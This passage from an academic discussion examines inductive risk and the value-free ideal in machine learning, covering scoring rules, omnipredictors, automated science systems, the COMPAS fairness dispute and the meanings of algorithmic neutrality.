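Rudner anticipated this proposal in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right degree of confidence. She could be wrong about that too, so the same argument applies. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. According to Johnson, later defenders of the value-free ideal add that being confident to some degree isn't an act, so someone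 who feels 70 per cent sure that it will rain hasn't decided anything.

Another difficulty, raised by Carl Hempel, is that a scientist has to accept some evidence, for example that the sample was clean, to calculate the probability that the vaccine is safe. The philosophers Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, note that Jeffrey could assign probabilities to evidence as well. A scientist might be 98 per cent sure that the laboratory recorded the test correctly. This is coherent, but a scientist who did it for every instrument reading would never finish.

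Harvard and Winsberg think that philosophers who describe Jeffrey as having tried to rescue the value-free ideal misread him. They think he rejected only Rudner's claim that scientists must accept hypotheses, and left open whether scientists can do without values. In *Managing Values in Science*, Winsberg (2024) denies outright that Jeffrey thought probabilities would keep scientists value-free. Jeffrey's last paragraph supports them, since he says there that the difficulties "may be fatal" to the view that scientists should only assign probabilities.

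Whether the proposal saves the value-free ideal depends partly on what a probability is. On one view, the evidence fixes a single correct probability for each hypothesis. A scientist can then simply calculate it, but only if she knows the correct logic of probability and applies it without error. If several logics are acceptable, as Rudolf Carnap held, she has to choose one on practical grounds.

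On the other view, developed by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a person's own degree of belief, and any coherent set of beliefs is allowed. There is no correct probability for the person to get wrong. But Harvard and Winsberg point out that *telling* someone a probability is an action, and people choose their actions with the consequences in mind. A doctor who thinks a lump has a 5 per cent chance of being cancer might say "10 per cent" because she fears the patient will otherwise skip the biopsy.

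An honest doctor would say 5 per cent. Winsberg thinks honesty is not enough, because people often can't separate their beliefs from their preferences. Suppose you ask a friend whether you have time to cross the road before a truck arrives, and she says no. Her answer depends on how fast she thinks the truck is going and on how much she would hate to see you hit. She may not be able to say how much each contributed.

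A program has an advantage over a doctor here. If engineers build it to calculate a probability and then compare it with a threshold, they can look up the two numbers separately. It also won't skew its estimates out of worry for a patient, as a doctor might. How good the estimates are still depends on what its makers trained it to do.

### Scoring forecasts

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier suggested using a scoring rule to discourage forecasters from shading their estimates. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by reporting exactly what they believe.

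Squared error is a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who says that an event has probability *q* receives a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If she really believes that the probability is *p*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports *q* = *p*. Logarithmic loss is proper too. It gives a penalty of −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. The absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome is not proper, because someone who is 60 per cent sure expects a penalty of 0.48 if she says so, but 0.40 if she claims to be certain.

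Engineers often train classifiers with one of the two proper rules. But a rule that rewards honesty doesn't settle which of two honest forecasters is more accurate. Suppose that two people forecast three events, all of which then happen:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Second event | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Third event | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Total squared error | **0.97** | 1.01 |
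| Total logarithmic loss | 4.01 | **2.60** |

A is more accurate by squared error and B by logarithmic loss. A was nearly right twice and badly wrong once. Squared error penalizes one bad forecast by at most 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability forecast for an event that happens gets closer to zero.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper scoring rule amounts to a weighted average over users with different decision thresholds, so choosing a rule also means choosing how much weight each user gets. Squared error gives all thresholds between 0 and 1 the same weight. Logarithmic loss gives much more weight to thresholds close to 0 or 1, which belong to people for whom one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Someone who evacuates a building at a 5 per cent risk of fire would have stayed inside on A's third forecast and left on B's.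 An engineer who prefers logarithmic loss therefore gives more weight to the needs of such users, perhaps without knowing it.

Under every proper scoring rule, the true probabilities are the best forecast. Johnson's superhuman engineer would not have to choose between rules if she could find exactly how often the event occurs for each combination of features. Other engineers have to compare models that are all somewhat wrong, and different rules can rank those models differently.

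Later training can also make a program's probabilities less reliable. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the probabilities the model assigned to its answers on a multiple-choice test closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but matched it less closely after the stage that made the model a more helpful and cautious assistant. OpenAI's practical aims had affected the probabilities, even though the model had no motive to distort them.

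### One predictor for many loss functions

If Karaca's bank had a model that returned probabilities, it could apply its costs after training. But this doesn't always work well.

Suppose a bank has records of 300 borrowers, 100 at each of three levels of savings. It thinks a bad loan is as bad as refusing five good customers, so it should refuse anyone whose chance of failing to repay is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The table compares three sets of predictions:

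| Savings | Share who failed to repay | Best straight line | Same average for everyone | Corrected group by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 33% | 18% | 40% |
| Medium | 5% | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| High | 10% | 3% | 18% | 10% |
| Whom the bank refuses | | low and medium | everyone | low |
| Total cost | | 205 | 245 | 135 |

The fitted line has the smallest squared error of any straight line on these data. But a bank that applies its threshold to the line's predictions refuses 95 medium savers who would have repaid. The simple rule "refuse low savings" would have cost only 135. The threshold was right for the bank's costs, but the line's predictions were a poor basis for applying it.

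Calibration alone does not solve the problem. Predicting 18 per cent for every borrower is perfectly calibrated, since about 18 per cent of them failed to repay, but it gives the worst result of the three.

In 2021 the computer scientists Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues showed how to do better. They call a predictor an *omnipredictor* if people can adapt it afterwards to any of a large family of loss functions. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that it gives for a person with features *x*, and let *y* be what actually happens. An engineer picks a set *C* of comparison rules and a family of loss functions. For every loss function ℓ in the family, there must be a way *k* of turning probabilities into decisions such that

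average of ℓ(*y*, *k*(*f*(*x*))) ≤ smallest average of ℓ(*y*, *c*(*x*)) for any rule *c* in *C*, plus *ε*.

Here *ε* is a small margin of error, and *k* gives the decision that would have the lowest expected loss if the predicted probability were correct. The learning algorithm doesn't need to know which loss function a user will choose, but the user still does nearly as well as with the best comparison rule for that loss.

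The method relies on multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018 to make predictions fairer. The algorithm starts with any predictor, such as the average for everyone. It then uses the comparison rules to look for groups in which people with the same prediction fail to repay more or less often than predicted. When it finds one, it corrects the prediction for that group and searches again. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the search must end. In the example, the algorithm would find that much more than 18 per cent of low savers fail to repay, and would eventually arrive at the figures in the last column of the table.

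The 2021 proof covers loss functions that are convex and don't change too abruptly, including squared error and any fixed weighting of false alarms and misses. Two banks with different attitudes to risk could therefore share one predictor, much as Jeffrey's doctor and vet share one probability. Engineers don't have to build how bad different errors are into training for losses of this kind, though they often do, as Karaca points out.

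The guarantee doesn't rebut the gap argument because, like the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, it only ensures a result nearly as good as the best rule in *C*, and choosing *C* is an inductive assumption. Someone also has to choose which outcome to predict. A bank can weigh predictions of missed payments however it likes, but it can't turn them into predictions of which customers a loan would leave without enough food.

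Some users may want more than a low average loss, such as a program that refuses good customers at the same rate in two neighbourhoods. Lunjia Hu and colleagues extended omnipredictors to some constraints of this sort in 2022, but whoever trains the predictor has to take the relevant groups into account beforehand. Decisions can also change outcomes, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to miss payments. Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo studied this problem the same year, but their method needs data on outcomes under different decisions, which a bank that has always charged similar borrowers the same rate doesn't have.

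### Which model produces the probability?

Johnson reports an argument by the philosopher Daniel Steel that applies to any complex statistical analysis. Before analysts can calculate a probability, they must choose a type of probability distribution. A bad choice may cause harm, so the error argument applies to this choice too.

Suppose a river's highest level each year averages 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a town has a flood wall 6 metres high. If the yearly levels follow a bell curve, the river has about a 0.13 per cent chance of rising above the wall each year, or once in 740 years. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which makes extreme values more likely, the chance is about 0.72 per cent, or once in 140 years. Both curves have the same average and standard deviation, and thirty years of records might fit them about equally well.

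An analyst might pick the second curve because a flood would be terrible. But then the town would count the harm twice, once in the probability and again when it decided how much to spend on the wall, and it couldn't undo this without knowing her reason. She would do better to report both figures. Steel is right that the analyst can't calculate a single probability without choosing a model, but she can report more than one.

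Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal by arguing that scientists can hedge a claim until it is no longer open to reasonable doubt. For example, the analyst could replace the risky claim that the wall will hold for the next century with the safer one that the yearly risk is 0.13 per cent on one model that fits the records and 0.72 per cent on another. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, accepts that hedging can reduce uncertainty, but thinks that scientists often can't remove what remains without making their results meaningless. If the analyst considered every curve compatible with thirty years of records, she might have very little to say about a flood that nobody has seen.

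### Decisions when the data fix only a range

Economists have studied how much one can conclude without choosing a model. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends this research to philosophers. In this research, a quantity is *partially identified* if the data and the assumptions that people can credibly defend narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

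Missing data are a simple case. Suppose 1,000 patients take a new drug and doctors lose touch with 200 of them. Of the other 800, 480 recover. If none of the missing patients recovered, the recovery rate was 48 per cent, and if all of them did, it was 68 per cent. A learning algorithm that ignores the missing patients will estimate 60 per cent, which is correct only if the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the rest. Studying a million patients would not narrow the range if doctors still lost touch with a fifth of them.

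Manski criticises researchers for "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody can defend. He also sees no good reason to believe that the simplest of several theories is the most likely to be true. Researchers can report the whole range of predictions instead of picking one theory, and show how the range shrinks as they add assumptions. Readers who disagree about the assumptions can then see which conclusions depend on them.

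Reporting a range partly answers the gap argument, because a learner that does so relies on fewer inductive assumptions, but it still needs some. In the small spam filter, a learner that kept all eight surviving rules would have to report a probability of spam between 0 and 100 per cent for an unmarked kind of message.

A range also makes the user's decision harder. Suppose doctors know that an older drug cures 55 per cent of patients. One doctor compares the worst cases and chooses the older drug, because 55 is more than the new drug's minimum of 48. Another chooses the new drug, because she wants to limit how far her choice could fall short of the best one. The new drug could fall short by at most 7 percentage points (55 − 48), while the older drug could fall short by up to 13 (68 − 55).

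They agree about the evidence and the value of a recovery, but not about how cautious to be. Jeffrey complained in 1956 that always preparing for the worst case makes sense only if nature is working against us, and that nobody had explained when such caution is appropriate. Under Manski's approach, the researcher can at least leave this judgement to the doctors. A program that assigns patients to one treatment or the other can't leave it to them, because its makers must build in some rule for such cases.

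### What an ideal reasoner would do

Dressel asks whether Rudner's argument works even against an ideal scientist, who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias, and gives scientific progress priority over everything else. When she decides whether to use a model or accept a result, she weights scientific benefits by *T* and all other effects by 1 − *T*.

Suppose she is deciding whether to accept that a pesticide is harmless. For science, accepting the claim when it is false is as bad as failing to accept it when it is true, but for public health it is nine times as bad. If *T* is 1, she should accept the claim when its probability is above 50 per cent. If *T* is ½, the threshold is about 83 per cent, and if *T* is 0, it is 90 per cent.

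She can always set *T* to 1, so Dressel concludes that the error argument doesn't *force* her to use non-epistemic values. A critic might object that setting *T* to 1 is itself a moral judgement. Dressel answers that this choice only presupposes that she may ignore the practical effects, which anyone who accepts the value-free ideal already believes.

Dressel thinks the ideal scientist should not toss a coin when two options are equally good for science and one is better for people. Such ties are more common than they seem, because the evidence often supports only a range of probabilities, such as 30 to 40 per cent, rather than an exact one. But if one option is clearly better for science, she should take it.

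That last conclusion follows almost directly from the priorities Dressel stipulated for her at the start. A hospital may have no reason to want a program with the same priorities. Dressel allows that real scientists may sometimes be right to put other benefits first.

### How many systems stop at a probability?

Johnson takes seriously the idea that reporting only probabilities could "relocate" the value-free ideal. The maker of COMPAS, for instance, presents its scores as a first step, after which people interpret the result and make a plan. A judge could use the same score to decide on bail or to choose who should get help staying out of trouble. On this view, the risk of error lies in the judge's decision, not in the program.

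Critics of Jeffrey objected that human scientists are nothing like the perfect reasoners his proposal seems to need. Johnson suggests that a computer might come closer, but also cites Wendy Parker and Winsberg, who argue that more computing power can make the problem worse because modellers' early decisions compound in a complicated model and affect its probabilities.

Johnson then grants, for the sake of argument, that assigning probabilities might be value-free, but argues that this would help very little. Most learning programs also classify cases or trigger decisions, so few would qualify as value-free. And the argument against demarcation would still apply to the methods that produce the probabilities, since it doesn't depend on anyone accepting a hypothesis.

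Johnson's first reason is true of most deployed systems when each is considered as a whole. But a spam filter that deletes messages still contains a part that estimates probabilities, which engineers can design, test and replace separately. If a bank combines an omnipredictor with its own costs, the complete system is value-laden, but a critic who objects to the costs is not objecting to the predictor. Defenders of the value-free ideal may be content if it holds only for the part that estimates probabilities. How much this achieves depends on Johnson's second reason, which is less well supported because engineers can sometimes base a method on facts about the subject.

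Leaving the values to users also requires users to make the value judgements themselves. Johnson cites evidence that risk scores influence judges' rulings, whatever the makers intended. A user who has never thought about how bad each kind of mistake would be may simply treat anything above 50 per cent as a yes, in which case nobody has made the value judgement that the provider left to users.

### Laboratories without scientists

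Sikorski and Liu think that automated science supports the value-free ideal. Their example is the Robot Scientist, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2004. The machine studied what certain genes do in yeast. It proposed hypotheses, chose experiments to test them, ran the experiments with a laboratory robot, and discarded the hypotheses that the results contradicted. Sikorski and Liu argue that only epistemic values are involved when such a system constructs and tests hypotheses.

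A robot that studied yeast is a better example for defenders of value-free algorithms than a filter or a loan program. The robot did more than report probabilities, since it rejected hypotheses. But its mistakes mainly affected what biologists believed about yeast, so its makers could reasonably judge those mistakes by how much they would slow research.

However, the robot chose its experiments partly on cost. King and colleagues programmed it to keep down the expected cost of finding the right hypothesis, including the price of the chemicals. They reported that this approach cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as picking at random. Sikorski and Liu can reply that cost didn't influence what the robot concluded from the evidence it gathered. That is a fair defence of the ideal, but it makes their claim narrower than it first sounds.

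More recent systems also make decisions that go beyond probabilities. A-Lab, which researchers in Berkeley introduced in 2023, makes new inorganic materials. If less than half of a recipe's product is the intended material, the system tries another recipe. Its makers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, but other chemists argued that its automatic analysis had misidentified some of the products. The 50 per cent threshold is a convention, and a manufacturer that needed a pure material would want a higher one.

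The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI presented in 2024, uses language models to propose machine learning research, run the experiments and write the papers. Its automatic reviewer scores papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. On past conference submissions, the reviewer wrongly rejected fewer papers than human reviewers typically do, but wrongly accepted more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to lose a discovery compared with publishing a misleading paper. Dressel's ideal scientist could weigh the two errors by their effects on science alone, but a paper about a medical treatment would also affect patients.

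These systems fit Johnson's claim that most programs go on to make decisions, since they select experiments, stop when a result is good enough and state conclusions. Some automated research avoids the error argument in a different way, by finding mathematical proofs that a computer then checks line by line. A program that does this draws no inductive conclusion about the theorem, but laboratory hypotheses cannot be checked this way.

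Sikorski and Liu's claim is least convincing where automated science is closest to practical use. In 2015 King and other researchers described a later robot, Eve, which looks for drugs against tropical diseases such as malaria. Eve tests some of the compounds in a collection and uses the results to predict which of the others are worth testing. The researchers defended this method with an economic model showing that it was cheaper than testing every compound. Any such calculation has to assign a monetary value to a promising drug that Eve never tests.

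## What do criminal-justice risk scores show?

A drug-hunting robot's mistakes are hard to trace to particular people, but mistakes in the risk scores American courts use are easier to study because researchers can compare defendants' scores with their later arrests. One such comparison, of the commercial tool COMPAS, started the best-known dispute about fairness in algorithms.

### COMPAS in Broward County

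Northpointe, a company now called Equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, as Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. None of the questions is about race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret.

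ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Officials there used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters matched the scores with criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives error rates for 7,214 people, most of them black or white, and treats medium and high scores together as "higher risk":

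| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those with no new arrest, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because black defendants who had no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Differences in criminal history explain only part of this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated that among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

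Northpointe's defence relied on the last row of the table, where a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for black and white defendants. This property is called predictive parity. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also about equally well calibrated for both races. ProPublica replied that this was how the judges who use the scores see it, and that defendants "wrongly classified as future criminals" see it differently.

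Northpointe's defence works less well for women. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women rated high risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men, so the same rating meant a lower risk for a woman. The company offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall share with a new arrest from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also raised the figures in the last row of the table, but it hardly changed the two error rates in dispute, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

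### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. The proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
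- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. Among flagged people, the ratio of non-reoffenders to reoffenders is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who don't reoffend gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

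If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false-positive rates have to differ. The table applies the formula to two invented groups with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 600 |
| Reoffenders (base rate) | 300 (50%) | 180 (30%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 195 | 117 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 130 | 78 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
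| False-positive rate | 130 of 300 = 43% | 78 of 420 = 19% |

An engineer could make the false-positive rates equal by giving up one of the other equalities. To lower group A's rate to 19 per cent while keeping its PPV at 0.6, the tool would have to miss 72 per cent of group A's reoffenders instead of 35 per cent. Chouldechova found that doing the same with the COMPAS data would mean missing about 70 per cent of black reoffenders. Using different cut-offs for the two groups may be better, but then "higher risk" would mean something different for each group.

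Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The score must be calibrated within each group, reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders. Even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to human judges who estimate risk without a computer.

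More cases of the same kind would not remove the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues find it even when they assume that the makers of the score know exactly how often people with each combination of features reoffend. More informative features could reduce the conflict by bringing predictions closer to perfect, but much of what leads someone to reoffend happens after the prediction.

Better records of crime might also help, because an arrest is only a rough sign of an offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If 360 people in each of the two invented groups reoffended, but police caught 300 in group A and only 180 in group B, the recorded base rates would be 50 and 30 per cent, as in the table, although the true rates were equal. In that case, an engineer with a complete record of crimes could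 satisfy all the conditions at once, but nobody has such a record.

### Risk scores in court since 2016

Courts still use risk scores widely. *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), by OPPAGA, the Florida legislature's research office, reports that 22 of the 33 programmes surveyed used risk tools in 2024, in more than 122,000 screenings. COMPAS is not among the tools it names.

Some states have set conditions for using these tools. California requires pretrial agencies to check the validity of their tools at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, and the council publishes a yearly report that examines possible bias. *State Laws on RATs*, a guide to legislation on risk assessment tools, describes an Idaho bill that would bar courts from using a tool until someone had shown it to be "free of bias" against legally protected groups. To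 apply that test to COMPAS, an official would first have to decide whether bias means unequal error rates or unequal predictive value. In *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil-rights groups, argues that courts should release most people before trial and not use the scores.

In Broward County, COMPAS seems to have lowered the rate of confinement for both black and white defendants but widened the gap between them. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted it. Judges became much less likely to confine people with low scores and much more likely to confine people with high ones. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail could welcome the overall drop, while someone who mainly wants equal treatment could object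 to the wider racial gap.

Judges in four large American courts cited risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions, according to interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

How a tool presents its result can also affect decisions. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 per cent in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the released person commits a violent crime. Whoever decides which scores lead to a lenient recommendation therefore influences who goes free, even if the judge makes the final decision.

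### Is the fairness dispute about inductive risk?

Johnson regards the dispute over COMPAS as an instance of the argument from inductive risk. People who want equal false-positive rates believe that wrongly labelling black defendants as dangerous does great harm. They therefore want courts to demand more evidence before making that judgement, or not to make it at all. Johnson adds, following the philosopher Clinton Castro, that the criminal justice system already burdens black Americans more, so the same mistake may harm them more. Defenders of risk scores also appeal to harm, arguing that judges would probably be more biased without the scores.

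Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 15 times as bad, the threshold formula implies that a court should treat anyone with more than about a 6 per cent chance of reoffending as high risk. In ProPublica's data, 35 per cent of black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants with low scores had a new arrest. Correcting the sample would lower these figures, but not close to 6 per cent. A court that accepted the estimate would have to treat even the average low-scoring defendant as high risk. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must think that detaining people needlessly is worse than the estimate implies, which is a moral judgement.

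Judgements about harm do not by themselves support equal error rates. Suppose a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a miss for defendants in group A, because of what they already suffer, while the two mistakes are equally bad in group B. The thresholds should then be 60 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, but these may still produce unequal false-positive rates. Someone who wants equal rates needs a further principle about how to distribute mistakes between groups, which Rudner's argument doesn't provide because it concerns how much evidence is enough.

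### Fairness as a goal of learning

Justin Biddle, whose work on predicting reoffending came up earlier, thinks that values enter such tools at several stages. Sterkenburg quotes Biddle's list from 2022, and COMPAS illustrates most of it:

- Identifying and framing the problem. Officials could ask who will be arrested again, or what help would keep a person out of trouble.
- Choosing data and deciding what the model should be able to do. Arrest records are available, but they partly reflect where the police look.
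- Balancing accuracy against explainability.
- Choosing a conception of fairness, such as predictive parity or equal error rates.
- Choosing the form of the output. COMPAS groups its ten scores under three labels, and calling a 4 "low" and a 5 "medium" may influence a judge.
- Deciding how much to disclose when people use the tool. Northpointe kept its calculation secret.

This list shows that the makers of such a tool can make moral judgements at many points, but not that they need values to get from data to a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that a fairness criterion can be part of the *goal* of learning rather than one of the assumptions that connect data to a conclusion. If a county tells an engineer to equalise false-positive rates, she still needs inductive assumptions to predict which defendants will reoffend, for example that people with similar records behave similarly. She also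 needs such assumptions to achieve fairness, because equal error rates in last year's records don't guarantee equal error rates next year.

On this view, the fairness conflict supports the error argument more than the gap argument. No tool can meet every fairness criterion, but this limit concerns the goals people might set and has little bearing on how a learner should generalise once they have set one.

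Johnson can reply that an engineer may also use fairness to choose among equally accurate models. The moral aim then helps determine what the tool predicts about a particular defendant, which is very close to filling the gap. Sterkenburg could describe the same choice as pursuing a more precise goal. Both descriptions seem reasonable, and either way the engineer needs a moral reason for choosing one model over another. The descriptions differ on whether that reason is part of the inference or part of the problem the engineer has been asked to solve.

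### Does every fairness measure measure fairness?

The conflict between measures matters less if fairness does not require some of them. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that it does not require most of the usual ones. In his main example, people in two rooms each toss a coin. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and someone uses the labels to predict the results.

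For example, room A might have 30 people whose coins land heads 80 per cent of the time and 10 whose coins land heads 20 per cent of the time, while room B has the reverse. The predictor predicts heads for every 80 per cent coin and tails for the others. In room A we should expect 14 tails, including 6 from people predicted to get heads, so the false-positive rate is 43 per cent. In room B we should expect 26 tails, including 2 from people predicted to get heads, so the rate is 8 per cent. But each prediction was based only on the person's own coin and used the best possible information about it, so it is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone in room A.

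Hedden concluded that, of the usual measures, only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness. The predictor meets this condition because, in either room, 80 per cent of the people whose coins have an 80 per cent chance of heads should get heads.

Eleonora Viganò and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that courts are different because a coin's label describes that coin, while a defendant's score depends on what *other* people with similar records did. They argued that this difference matters morally, so unequal error rates may still be unfair when predictions about people come from data about similar people. Another possible difference is that chance could have put the people in the two rooms, while past injustice may help to explain why two racial groups have different arrest rates.

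Hedden's example shows that a difference in false-positive rates doesn't by itself prove that a predictor is unfair. ProPublica's figures therefore don't establish unfairness without a further argument, perhaps about policing or the harm of detention. Calibration isn't enough to prove fairness either. A tool that gave every black defendant in the Broward data a 51 per cent risk and every white defendant 39 per cent would be calibrated within each group, but it would ignore everything the individual defendants had done.

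Whether a score leads to unfair treatment also depends on how people use it. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and notes that some officials use risk scores to decide who should get help. In that case, someone wrongly rated high-risk might attend a training course they don't need rather than spend a night in jail.

### A limit for someone else to set

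In 2019 the statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum proposed a way to predict reoffending independently of race. As Johnson explains, their method limits how much the distribution of predictions may differ between racial groups. They set the limit at zero, so the same share of each group receives each level of risk, a condition computer scientists call statistical parity.

Leaving race out of the data would not achieve this, because other features can stand in for it. It can help to replace a feature such as the number of earlier arrests with the person's rank within their own racial group. A black defendant with four earlier arrests and a white defendant with two might then get the same value, if each had more arrests than 60 per cent of their group.

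Johndrow and Lum chose parity because they had no data on actual crimes, only on substitutes such as new arrests, which reflect bias against black people. In the invented example where police catch more of group A's reoffenders, the tool flags 325 people in A and 195 in B, although equal numbers reoffend. Parity would make the numbers flagged equal. But if the recorded difference in reoffending were real, parity would mean flagging fewer of group A's reoffenders, more of group B's non-reoffenders, or both. Chouldechova thinks parity is hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

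Which situation is closer to the truth is a factual question, but researchers can't answer it from arrest records alone. In the meantime, someone has to decide which mistake to risk. Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that their choice is open to dispute and leave "policymakers and ethicists" to evaluate it.

Johnson praises this openness. If all these algorithms depend on values anyway, a design can't be faulted for including an ethical decision, and it is better to make that decision where other people can see and challenge it. Even someone who rejects part of Johnson's argument, and thinks the predictions themselves could be value-free, can want a county to state openly which kind of fairness it has chosen.

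Johnson is less convinced by parity itself. If a false accusation harms black defendants more, giving both groups the same distribution of scores may not be enough, and there may be a case for favouring a group that has suffered past injustice. Parity between men and women also seems misguided, because women commit fewer crimes overall. Johndrow and Lum repeatedly acknowledge such limits in their method.

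People also belong to several groups at once. A young black woman's race, sex and age might each call for a different adjustment to her score, and one could raise it while another lowers it. Johnson doubts that any formula can settle such cases and wants people who know moral philosophy, critical race theory and gender studies to assess each use of these tools in its own setting.

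## If values cannot be removed, what can neutrality still mean?

*Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, assuring the US Congress in 2018 that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". If the error argument is right and "neutral" means free of moral and practical values, this cannot be true of any program whose mistakes matter to people. But Pichai was responding to complaints of political bias, and a search engine can treat two parties alike even if somebody's values helped to shape it.

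### Four meanings of "neutral"

The word has at least four meanings. They come apart even for a spam filter that has to handle campaign mail from two political parties:

- No values at all. Nobody's aims influence the filter. No useful program is neutral in this sense, not even the payroll program, which doesn't use induction.
- Only epistemic values in inference. This is the value-free ideal, and the argument from induction is aimed at it.
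- Even-handedness. The filter favours neither party.
- Values chosen by those entitled to choose. Someone has to decide how bad it is to lose a campaign message. The filter is neutral if the users or the law decided this, and not an engineer with a favourite party.

An engineer might make the filter even-handed because she thinks voters morally ought to hear from both sides. The filter would then be both value-laden and neutral, like a referee who cares about fair play. The argument from induction doesn't rule this out. But it implies that somebody must choose the filter's values, which makes the question of who is entitled to choose them more pressing.

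Even-handedness can mean applying the same standard to all mail or giving both parties the same result, and a filter can't always do both. Suppose each party sends 1,000 messages, and users regard 300 of party A's and 100 of party B's as spam. A perfectly accurate filter applies the same standard to all the messages and deletes 300 from A and 100 from B. To delete 200 from each party, it would have to deliver 100 unwanted messages from A and delete 100 wanted ones from B. As with COMPAS, people who want equal treatment have to say which kind they mean.

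### Neutral relative to an aim

Phillips-Brown starts from the value-free ideal and generalises it. Science aims at truth, so scientists are not neutral if values that don't lead to truth influence the core of their work. A search engine aims to show relevant pages, so it is neutral only if no value other than relevance affects the ranking. On this definition, a copying machine that refuses to copy banknotes isn't neutral, but that isn't a fault.

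Phillips-Brown argues that search engines can't be neutral in this sense because relevance has several dimensions. Suppose someone types "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes an obscure hurricane. Another is short but covers Hurricane Katrina, which is much better known. The idea of relevance doesn't determine how to weigh detail against fame. The searcher's purpose sometimes does, but a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no such purpose. The engine still has to put one page first, so some other value must help to decide.

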